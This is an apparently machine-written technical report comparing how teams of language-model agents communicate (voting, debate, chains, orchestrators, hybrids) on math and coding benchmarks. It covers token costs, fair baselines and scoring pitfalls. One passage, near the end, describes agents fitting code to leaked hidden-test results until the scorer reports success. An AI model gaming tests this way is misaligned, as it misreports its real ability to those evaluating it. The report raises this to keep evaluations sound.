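# Comparing centralized, debate, sequential and hybrid communication among language-model agents on reasoning benchmarks

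## Agents, message graphs and reasoning benchmarks

A language-model agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, with its own instructions, its own record of the work so far and sometimes tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code. Several agents working on one problem form a multi-agent system. They may criticize each other's answers, pass partial work from one agent to the next, or report to one agent in charge. Researchers often test these systems on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. It is unclear when exchanging messages produces something that one agent, or a plain vote among agents that never communicate, would not.

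In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's reasoning and revise over several rounds, and called this debate. Other groups that year built teams in which each agent played a role. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them: CAMEL, where one agent plays a user and another an assistant, and MetaGPT, which works like an assembly line with written procedures for each role. Of the 141 debate studies reviewed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), 14 date from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, before the search ended that July. Doubts also grew, because a team of four calls the model at least four times where a single agent might call it once, so a higher score may come entirely from the extra computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*,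 Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) chose their arrangements to separate the effect of coordination from gains "merely from increased compute through ensembling", that is, from pooling several attempts.

### Tokens, context and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This sequence, called the context, has a maximum length and holds the instructions, the problem, any tool results, any messages from other agents and the text the model has produced so far. The probabilities depend only on the context and the model's fixed parameters. An agent can therefore take account of another agent's work only if the software has copied that work into its context, which is all that "reading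 a message" means here.

The software that runs a language model usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has written "72 − 54 =" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "18" and 0.1 to "28". If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about one try in ten continues with 28, and the rest of that solution builds on a wrong figure. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The odds of 18 against 28 are 7 to 1 at T = 1 and 49 to 1 at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

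How well a single sample measures a model's ability depends on the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports the chance that one sampled program from Codex, an early code-writing model, passes its tests. The chance was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string. One run on the second function is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability. Researchers also set the temperature to suit the purpose. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used T = 0 when the model had one guess per problem and T = 0.7 when it had a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more diverse, which helps if only one of them has to be right.

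### What counts as one agent

Tran and colleagues write an agent's output as y = m(o, e, x), where m is the model, o its objective, e its environment or context, and x the input. In practice, the objective and the role are written in a system prompt, which is standing instructions at the start of the context. An agent with tools runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a web search or code to run, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

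Kim and colleagues count all of this as a single agent as long as one model instance does the work in one sequential loop. They also count self-reflection, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, as single-agent work. Neither the number of calls nor the number of different models determines how many agents there are. Four agents can be four runs of one model that differ only in their prompts, contexts and random sampling.

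### Five ways to connect four agents

The topology of a team is a directed graph whose nodes are the agents. In Tillmann's (2025) *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, an edge 1→2 means that agent 2 can see agent 1's output. The edges don't specify when agents write. Two agents with edges in both directions can write at the same time or take turns, and if they take turns, the later one has more in its context. Motger and colleagues treat timing as a separate property, the protocol, but topology here also includes timing because the two belong together when comparing teams.

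An invented word problem will serve for all five arrangements:

> A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls. She sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and 5 more in the afternoon. How many rolls are left?

The baker makes 72 rolls, sells 54 in the morning, has 18 left at noon and ends the day with 13. Suppose agents 1 to 4, each working alone, answer 13, 49, 13 and 23. Agent 2 mistook three quarters for the fraction left instead of the fraction sold, and calculated 54 − 5 = 49. Agent 4 read the problem correctly but miscalculated 72 − 54 as 28, so it answered 23.

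In the independent arrangement, there are no edges between the agents. Each sees only the problem, and a vote counted outside the group decides the result. The answer 13 gets two votes and 49 and 23 get one each, so the system returns 13. This is independent sampling with a vote, also called self-consistency when one model gives all the answers. Kim and colleagues use "independent" somewhat differently. Their aggregator concatenates the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their figures for independent agents don't measure majority voting.

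In its usual form, debate has all twelve possible edges, so each of the four agents sends its solution to the other three. The four separate answers are round zero. In round one, each agent answers again with the problem, its own solution and the other three solutions in its context. Agent 4 may now find that the others have 18 where it has 28, and change its answer from 23 to 13. A change like this from a wrong answer to a right one after communication is called a correction. But agent 3 may adopt agent 2's reading of "three quarters" and move from 13 to 49, which is a corruption, a right answer that becomes wrong after communication. If only these two answers change, 13 and 49 tie with two votes each, whereas 13 would have won before the debate. Further rounds repeat the exchange. The system then needs a way to choose one answer, and Tillmann finds three in common use: a majority vote,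 a judge (one agent with the power to decide) and consensus.

A sequential chain needs only the edges 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4. The designer can divide the work so that agent 1 finds how many rolls the baker made, agent 2 how many remained at noon and agent 3 how many remained in the evening, while agent 4 checks the result. If agent 2 passes on 54 instead of 18, agent 3 subtracts correctly but gets the wrong answer, 49. Agent 4 has the problem and agent 3's output, so it would have to redo the noon step to find the error. Some chains pass on the whole record instead, which adds the edges 1→3, 1→4 and 2→4 and lets agent 4 see the faulty step. In other chains, every agent receives the full problem and a draft solution to improve. In all these chains, the system returns the last agent's answer without a vote.

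In a centralized system, one agent exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate among themselves. With agent 1 in the middle, the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 2→1, 3→1 and 4→1. Agent 1, which many papers call the orchestrator, can divide the problem among the others or give all of it to each of them. If it gives each of them the whole problem about the rolls, it gets back 49, 13 and 23. No answer has a majority, so agent 1 has to work out which solution is sound, and the final answer depends on how well it does that. It could also ask agent 4 about the subtraction, starting a second round. The graph does not determine all of these details. Kim and colleagues list further choices that the designer has to make, including whether the orchestrator may overrule the others, whether memory lasts from one round to the next and when the work stops.

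The hybrid system keeps those six edges and adds some direct ones between the other agents, such as 2→3 and 3→2. Agents 2 and 3 can then compare their answers, 49 and 13, before they report to agent 1. Agent 2 may adopt the correct answer, 13, so that agent 1 receives 13 twice and 23 once and can more easily choose correctly. Or agent 3 may adopt 49, so that agent 1 receives 49 twice and 23 once, and never receives the correct answer. Agent 4 has no link to agents 2 or 3, so it reports 23 in both cases.

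The arrangements differ considerably in how many model calls and messages they require. In the table, each turn an agent takes counts as one call, and each delivery of an agent's output to another agent counts as one message. The debate has one round after round zero. The central agent gives instructions once and combines the replies once. In the hybrid system, agents 2 and 3 exchange answers once and then answer again.

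| Arrangement (four agents) | Model calls | Steps that must wait for each other | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, with a vote | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Debate | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Sequential chain | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Centralized | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 4 | 8 |

These numbers grow at different rates. A debate among n agents over d rounds takes n(d + 1) calls and dn(n − 1) messages, so eight agents and two rounds need 24 calls and 112 messages. A centralized system of n agents, including the central one, takes rn + 1 calls and 2r(n − 1) messages over r rounds, or 17 calls and 28 messages for eight agents and two rounds. A chain of n agents takes n calls and n − 1 messages, but its calls must run one at a time. Published counts do not always match these. Kim and colleagues, whose agents use tools, multiply the calls by k, the largest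 number of turns an agent may take. They also count dn messages in a debate, as if an answer that several agents read were one message. Calls also differ in size, since a debater in round one has four solutions in its context and an independent agent has none.

### Benchmarks and how evaluators score them

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking them. GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) has about 8,500 school word problems like the one about the rolls, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model puts its final answer, which may be a fraction or an algebraic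 expression, in a marked box. The scoring program puts answers in a standard form before comparing them, so it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, ignores spaces and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) avoids that difficulty. The Mathematical Association of America gives students three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The exam has two versions, AIME I and AIME II. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, combines the two from 2025 into one 30-problem test and marks each answer by exact match.

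All three benchmarks score only the final answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) counts a solution as correct if its answer matches the reference answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues point out that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. This is a minor scoring problem for a single agent, but it matters more in a team because other agents may read the flawed argument and build on it. Final-answer scoring also limits which problems can be used. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports leaving out competition problems that require a proof or a construction.

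A program has no single right text, since very different programs can do the same thing, so coding benchmarks run the program and check what it does. (For the same reason agents cannot vote on code as they vote on a number.) HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, consists of 164 hand-written tasks. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. The program must pass all the tests for the task, 7.7 of them on average. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes. To estimate it for one task, the evaluator draws n programs, counts the c that pass and computes

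pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. If 3 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues note that for k above one the figure describes the best of k programs as picked by someone who already knows the tests. A team of agents has to hand in one program without that knowledge, and the figure to set beside its score is pass@1.

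*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It had 511 problems in May 2024. The model receives the problem statement with a few example tests, and its program must then pass a larger set of unseen tests, about 17 per problem. The score is pass@1. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so evaluators can keep only those that appeared after a model's training data ends.

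SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which software developers screened for clear wording and fair tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The agent receives the text of the report and the project's files, then finds and edits the code that needs changing without seeing the tests. The edit must make one set of failing tests pass, and a second set that already passed must still pass, to check that the edit has broken nothing else. OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark for its newest models, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but it is one of the six benchmarks on which Kim and colleagues compare agent teams.

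Kim and colleagues call tasks like this one agentic, meaning that the agent has to act over many steps, gather information that it cannot see at the start and adjust its plan to what it finds. In such a task, one agent may have opened a file that another has not, so its message can give the other agent a new fact. In the problem about the baker's rolls, every agent that has the problem text has all the facts from the beginning, so a message can add only another agent's reasoning about them.

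## Setting the single-agent baseline and matching the budget

A three-agent debate with two rounds after the initial answers calls the model nine times. To test whether the agents' messages helped, an evaluator needs a baseline that uses the same resources without communication, and must choose which resource to match.

### Baselines without communication

The weakest baseline is one answer from one agent. Researchers usually use chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

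Letting a single agent write longer answers often helps. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026) gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, this raised a Qwen model from 25.6 to 43.5 percent and a Llama model from 19.7 to 40.0, but a Ministral model fell from 24.7 to 18.7. The new prompt may explain some of these changes. All three models also stopped long before the limit (Qwen used 630 tokens, up from 207), so raising the limit does not by itself make models think for much longer.

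An agent can also revise its own work. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, tested one and two revisions with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. At the most favorable setting, revision added at most 4.3 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and some models gained nothing. Small gains can still be enough to match a team. In *The Cost of Consensus*, isolated self-correction with Qwen scored 61.0 percent on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8 percent for debate, and used less than a third of the tokens.

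Most papers treat independent sampling with a vote as the strongest baseline. With GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting raised GSM8K from 87.1 to 92.6 percent. Scores on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, hardly changed, but the MATH score unexpectedly fell from 50.9 to 37.7. This may be because many MATH answers are expressions, and a vote that counts 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the votes for the correct one. The experiments also included a baseline that few other papers use, in which one model plays every role of a multi-agent workflow. The better of two such workflows beat the vote on all four benchmarks, with 93.3 percent on GSM8K and 54.1 on MATH. Some of a team's gains may therefore come from its instructions, which a single agent could follow just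 as well.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, dispute that voting over independent attempts is stronger than revision. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at each problem, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts were either independent or each built on the ones before, and in both cases a vote over the attempts chose the answer. Revision won 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest gap was 76.7 percent against 30.0, for Qwen3-235B with six attempts on AIME 2025. The gaps on GPQA-Diamond were much smaller, at most 7.6 points for the four models other than Qwen3-235B. The token limit may explain part of revision's advantage, because an independent attempt that reaches the limit before finishing gives no answer, while a revising agent can continue from the unfinished work.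 The matched budget also counts only the tokens the models write, not the earlier attempts that a revising agent has to reread. Still, the result is a good reason to test a team against both baselines.

Coding tasks need a different baseline because agents cannot vote on programs. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the model judge its own programs instead. Sixteen threads work separately. In each, the model writes a program, checks it several times, and rewrites it if any check finds a fault, for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits the program with the most favorable verdicts, preferring earlier rounds in a tie because a mistaken criticism can spoil a correct program. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on this procedure and tested it on 456 hard contest problems. The system's pass@1 equaled the underlying model's pass@16,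 using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Because the threads never read each other's work, a coding team that only beats a single attempt is weak evidence that communication helps.

Authors disagree on whether independent sampling with a vote counts as single-agent. Kim and colleagues list independent agents among their multi-agent arrangements, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) does the same with what it calls an ensemble. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, also use "multi-agent" for models that answer separately before a coordinator merges the answers. These authors treat each separate run as an agent. Others count self-consistency as single-agent because it uses one model with one prompt, and no run affects another. If voting beats both a single answer and debate, the first group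 can therefore report that a multi-agent system won, and the second that a single agent did. This report treats independent sampling with a vote as a separate baseline, neither a single agent nor a communicating team.

### Why voting helps, and when it does not

Suppose a model gives five independent answers, each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

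The vote gains almost 14 points without any agent learning anything from another. This gain depends on the agents making different mistakes. If all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is right with probability 0.7, the same as a single answer.

A benchmark score of 70 percent can average over problems where majority voting helps and problems where it hurts. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) give each problem its own probability p of a correct answer. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below it. If a model always solves half the problems and solves each of the others with probability 0.4, its average is 0.7. Five votes leave the easy half at 1 but lower the chance of a correct majority on the hard half to 0.317, so the average falls to 0.659.

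In practice, the requirement for voting is less strict than this, since the correct answer needs only more votes than any other answer. Nguyen and colleagues measure how concentrated the errors are with c_w, the share of wrong answers that fall on the most common wrong one. The correct answer is ahead on average when its probability exceeds c_w/(1 + c_w), which is about 0.29 when c_w is 0.4.

They also estimate how much the samples' errors overlap. If ρ is the correlation between any two samples, n of them are worth

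n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent votes. For Qwen2.5-7B, ρ was about 0.35 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH500. Five samples are then worth 2.1 independent votes on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH500, and no number of samples is worth more than 1/ρ, or 2.9 and 1.5. Communication could be useful exactly where voting runs out, on problems where most samples share an error, but only if some agent can recognize the error when it reads a better argument.

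### What a debate costs in tokens

Take a debate among n agents with R rounds after the first answers. Each answer has m tokens and the question has q. Every agent writes 1 + R answers, so the debate generates

n(1 + R)m tokens.

In round zero, each agent reads only the question, which makes nq tokens. In each later round, each agent reads the question and all n answers from the round before, including its own, which makes q + nm. Altogether the debate reads

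nq + nR(q + nm) tokens.

Suppose three agents answer a 100-token question and then debate for two rounds, each reading all three previous answers in every round. If each answer is 500 tokens, they generate 4,500 tokens and read 9,900. Nine independent samples also generate 4,500 tokens but require reading only 900. The number of tokens read in debate grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the team to six doubles the generated tokens but raises the tokens read to 37,800.

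These figures assume that agents see only the latest round. If they see the whole transcript, they read nq(1 + R) + n²mR(R + 1)/2 tokens, or 14,400 in the example, and the debate uses 3.5 times as many tokens in total as the nine samples. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar ratio, 3.4, for a debate and a nine-sample vote that generated nearly the same number of tokens. If agents see only the latest round and still generate 500 tokens each but pass on 100-token summaries, the reading in the example falls from 9,900 tokens to 2,700.

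The number of independent samples to compare the debate against depends on which resource the evaluator holds equal. In the table, the agents see only the latest round, and an output token costs four times as much as an input token.

| Resource held equal | Amount the debate uses | Independent answers for the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 4,500 | 9 |
| Total tokens | 14,400 | 24 |
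| Money, in input-token prices | 27,900 | 13 |
| Money, with prompt caching | 21,780 | 10 |
| Elapsed time | 3 answers in a row | 3 batches, as large as the hardware allows |

With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when another prompt starts the same way. The row in the table is based on stored tokens costing a tenth of the usual price and all three debaters receiving the answers in the same order. In that best case, 6,800 of the 9,900 tokens read come from storage. If each agent's prompt starts with its own role description, the prompts differ from the first line onward and the saving mostly disappears.

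Another option is to match thinking tokens, as *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* does. A single agent can then put the team's whole reasoning budget into one long chain. Reading messages does not count toward this budget, so it favors the team compared with a budget of total tokens. Matching elapsed time favors the vote, because its samples can all run at once.

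Wang and colleagues argued early on for reporting scores against a budget. They measured calls, total tokens and money, and preferred total tokens because they best reflect both price and delay. Using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, enough for six agents to debate for three rounds (18 calls). The first six calls of that debate are independent samples, so its accuracy curve starts out the same as the vote's. From the seventh call on, the debate gained less per call. The vote regularly beat debate on four of five datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, and did about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several documents. Its lead was larger when they counted tokens. Answers also became less varied with each debate round, and they suspect that the agents were settling on shared errors.

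Some elaborate methods did beat a vote at equal budget. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues only the promising ones. This clearly beat the vote with GPT-4 on a number puzzle called Game of 24, but lost to it with GPT-3.5, probably because the weaker model could not rate its own partial solutions well enough.

### When thinking and reading share one budget

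Nguyen and colleagues turn the cost of reading into a theory of when debate can pay. They assume that each agent has a fixed window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. With n agents, messages of m tokens, a question of q tokens and a fixed overhead of c, the room left for thinking is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m.

Each additional agent therefore leaves every other agent m fewer tokens for thinking. The second assumption is that an agent with g thinking tokens is right with probability p_max · φ(g), where p_max is its accuracy with unlimited tokens and φ rises from 0 to 1. The curve is S-shaped, φ(g) = g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ), where g₀ is roughly the length of a typical solution and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises around that length. The final assumptions are that all agents are equally able and that the overlap between their errors stays the same at every group size.

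They measured p_max = 0.874, g₀ = 256 and κ = 6.9 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, in a setup with q = 128, c = 64 and m = 320. In a window of 2,000 tokens, an agent that reads no peers has 1,808 tokens to think. In a group of five, it has 528 tokens, about twice the length of a typical solution, and its predicted accuracy is 0.87. Adding a sixth agent leaves each with 208 tokens, and predicted accuracy drops to 0.17 because most solutions no longer fit.

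If messages add no ability, voting without messages can't do worse in this model. A sampler and a debater have the same p_max, the sampler has at least as much room, and more room never lowers accuracy. With the same number of voters and the same error overlap, the more accurate voters produce the more accurate vote. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its value lies mainly in the condition for an exception. Let Δp be the amount by which reading peers raises an agent's accuracy ceiling, and g_SC the room of an agent that reads none. Debate can win only if

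Δp · φ(g) > p_max · (φ(g_SC) − φ(g)).

The left side is the accuracy the agent gains from the messages, given the budget it has left. The right side is the accuracy it loses because that budget is smaller. In the example with five agents, the messages must raise the accuracy ceiling by about 0.6 points, which seems easily achievable. With six agents, they must raise it by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

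To test the theory, they ran the five models on GSM8K, MATH500 and two question-answering benchmarks, with groups of up to eight agents, one round of revision and seven windows between 1,200 and 6,500 tokens. The vote matched or beat debate in 915 of 980 settings, including 235 of 245 on GSM8K and 210 of 245 on MATH500. Under a stricter statistical test, the vote was significantly better in 57 percent of settings and debate in 0.5 percent, with no clear difference in the rest. The table shows accuracies in percent, averaged over the five models.

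| | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.8 | 55.0 |
| Vote, all group sizes | 89.1 | 60.4 |
| Debate, all group sizes | 75.5 | 44.2 |
| Vote, at debate's best group size | 89.7 | 59.9 |
| Debate, at its best group size | 88.8 | 58.3 |

Most of debate's deficit against the vote comes from groups that are too large for their window. With a well-chosen group size, debate trails by about one point on GSM8K and 1.5 points on MATH500. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the difference is within the noise at 6,000 tokens and above. With the same model and benchmark, debate scored 93.7 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for a single agent with an 8,192-token limit, but the single agent stopped after about 275 tokens, and a vote produced the same gain over it.

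They also measured Δp directly by fixing the space for thinking at 2,048 tokens and letting an agent read one peer's message. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.0 points and raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3, and the two models differed in the same way on a harder benchmark. Messages can therefore improve an agent's ability, at least for some models, but two models are too few to predict which.

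The most important assumption is that reading and reasoning share a limited context window. Many systems give each agent a context far larger than it needs, so reading doesn't reduce the space left for reasoning. In that case the theory no longer predicts a best group size, and the only remaining drawback is the extra reading. The five models also write short solutions, typically under 500 tokens. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens would run out of room in much larger windows than these models do.

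*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) used separate contexts and reached the opposite ranking. It compared 34 configurations on two broad reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH, with budgets up to 20 times that of one answer. Voting stopped improving at smaller budgets than debate and other multi-agent methods, which kept gaining, mainly on harder tasks. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a result in between, with debate slightly ahead of voting on average and many wins and losses canceling out. The case for voting is therefore strongest when tokens are scarce.

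### Six multi-agent workflows against one agent

Results are hard to compare across papers because each team uses its own prompts, tools and scoring. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six published multi-agent workflows on common software and compared them with a single agent. Every system used GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) with the same tools, scoring programs and limits on steps per execution. Each system ran three times on ten benchmarks with 3,302 problems in total.

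The abstract of the first version of *Do More Agents Help?*, from June 2026, reported that at most one of the six workflows beat the single agent and that the other five trailed it by 2.56 to 11.29 points. Those figures gave each benchmark equal weight. The October revision pools all problems, so larger benchmarks count for more. In it, EvoAgent, which uses an evolutionary method to search for good agent prompts, leads with 79.70 percent against 76.65 for the single agent. The other five trail the single agent by 1.71 to 8.76 points. About two thirds of EvoAgent's lead comes from one benchmark, BBH.

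The mathematics and coding results are quite different. The percentages below combine the three runs. MATH refers to 400 problems at the highest difficulty level, and AIME refers to the 30 problems from 2025.

| | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 94.2 | 67.7 | 48.9 | 85.0 | 68.5 |
| EvoAgent | 94.0 | 62.8 | 36.7 | 81.2 | 72.2 |
| LLM-Debate | 93.4 | 68.4 | 27.8 | 94.7 | 72.9 |
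| CAMEL | 85.5 | 60.8 | 26.7 | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| AutoGen | 87.4 | 41.1 | 17.8 | 61.1 | 73.8 |
| Jarvis | 88.8 | 60.4 | 25.6 | 88.8 | 75.1 |
| ChatEval | 85.3 | 60.8 | 4.4 | 85.5 | 76.1 |

In mathematics, only debate beats the single agent, and only on MATH, where it scores less than a point higher and uses 3.7 times the tokens. On AIME, every workflow is at least 12 points behind. In coding, four of the six workflows beat the single agent on HumanEval, and all six do on MBPP. Extra tokens can't explain all of the coding gains, because AutoGen scored five points higher than the single agent on MBPP while using about 2,600 tokens per problem, compared with about 14,000 for the single agent. The single agent may have been poorly set up for short programming tasks.

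The shared protocol does not match budgets, since a workflow can run several executions, each with its own step limit. Over all ten benchmarks, debate used 1.39 times the single agent's tokens and ChatEval used 4.34 times. Fu and colleagues also did not include a vote over independent answers. Their results therefore compare these complete systems with one agent but can't show whether debate's ten-point gain on HumanEval came from the messages or from having several attempts.

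The ranking changed again on GAIA, where it also depended on the model. GAIA is a set of 165 questions for a general assistant that can require searching the web and reading files. In a single run with GPT-4.1, Jarvis answered 46.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 37.6 percent for the single agent. Jarvis uses a controller to divide the task and assign the parts, and it used fewer tokens than the single agent. CAMEL and ChatEval also scored slightly higher than the single agent. With Qwen3-32B, all six workflows scored lower than the single agent, which answered 30.9 percent correctly, compared with 26.1 percent for Jarvis.

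The highest GAIA score, 66.7 percent, came from a team of agents that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code assembled during the run. The team also used GPT-4.1 and recorded about 53,000 tokens per question, while the single agent used 460,000. But the team ran on different software with different limits, so its 29-point lead could come from better tools and context handling as easily as from the agents' messages.

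## Choosing mathematics and coding tasks and sizing the test

In tests by Fu and colleagues, debate scored 21 points lower than the single agent on AIME but almost ten points higher on HumanEval. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which topology appears best. A useful benchmark leaves room for communication to improve scores and has enough questions to distinguish its effect from chance.

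### Room for messages to help

A benchmark that is too easy leaves few wrong answers to correct. If a single agent already solves 97 percent of the problems, a team can gain at most three percentage points, and it can lose far more by corrupting right answers. A benchmark can also be too hard, because two topologies that both score zero can't be ranked. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems settled none.

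The evaluator should also check how much of the possible improvement voting alone would achieve. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, examined a set of the hardest AIME problems and found that GPT-5 scored 69 percent on them but solved every one at least once in four tries. Voting can often correct such inconsistent performance, which leaves less for communication between agents to improve.

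A team can also gain by dividing the work, provided the parts don't depend on each other. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and different agents can follow different leads at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 93.6 percent on it for a team of ten, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team was also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens, though it cost more. The problem about the baker's rolls, like much contest mathematics, can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before. Large programming tasks divide more easily, into files or functions, as long as the agents agree on how the pieces fit together.

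### Voting on numbers and choosing programs

Every AIME answer is a whole number, so software can count the votes and grade the winning answer by exact match. Programs are harder to compare. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and gives one example, in which [3, 8, 5] returns 5. Program A sorts the list and returns the second value from the top. Program B removes duplicates and then does the same. Program C scans the list once, tracking the two largest distinct values. B and C are both correct but share almost no code. All three pass the example, but on [4, 9, 9] program A returns 9 instead of 4.

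A system can choose among such programs without any communication by running them. It first discards those that fail the examples in the problem statement. A model then writes more inputs, and the system runs the remaining programs on them and groups programs whose outputs all match. Here [4, 9, 9] separates A from B and C, and the system submits a program from the larger group. This is a vote on behavior, so it fails if most of the programs share a mistake. Alternatively, a model writes tests with expected outputs, and the system submits the program that passes the most. That can work even if only one program is correct, but a mistaken test that expects 9 would reject both B and C. A coding team's success should be attributed to its messages only if the team beats this kind of selection.

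The system must not use the tests that produce the final score to choose which program to submit. If each program independently has a 0.3 chance of being correct and the system may try five of them against the hidden tests, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Its score is then pass@5 rather than pass@1. Test results can leak in subtle ways, as when a central agent keeps assigning repairs until the scoring program reports success. Repeated reports of failure also let agents fit their code to the tests rather than to the task.

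Hidden tests can be wrong. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the issue report never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for behavior that the task description leaves out. Discussion among agents can't reveal a requirement that is missing from the report, so these tasks mostly add failures that no topology can fix. Other tests give unstable results. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, Anthropic left out 34 of 200 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests.

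Proofs in ordinary language have no common answer to vote on and no tests to run. For the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic had three models judge each of Opus 5's proofs and accepted a proof only if all three agreed. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid such judgments by requiring proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. A system may run this check any number of times while working, because passing it is the task. Independent attempts need no vote, since one accepted proof is enough. A team working in Lean therefore has to beat the best of all the independent attempts that the same money would buy, which is much harder than beating their majority vote.

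### Benchmarks that models have memorized or exhausted

The problems and solutions of a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. To check SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact published fix for one task from its ID and a fragment of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task and its fix from the ID alone.

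Contamination can distort a comparison of topologies even though every system uses the same models. It raises the baseline, leaving less room for improvement. In a heterogeneous team, one model may pass a memorized solution to the others, which looks like successful reasoning between agents. In a homogeneous team, all agents may reproduce the same memorized solution, so their answers agree more than their reasoning would justify.

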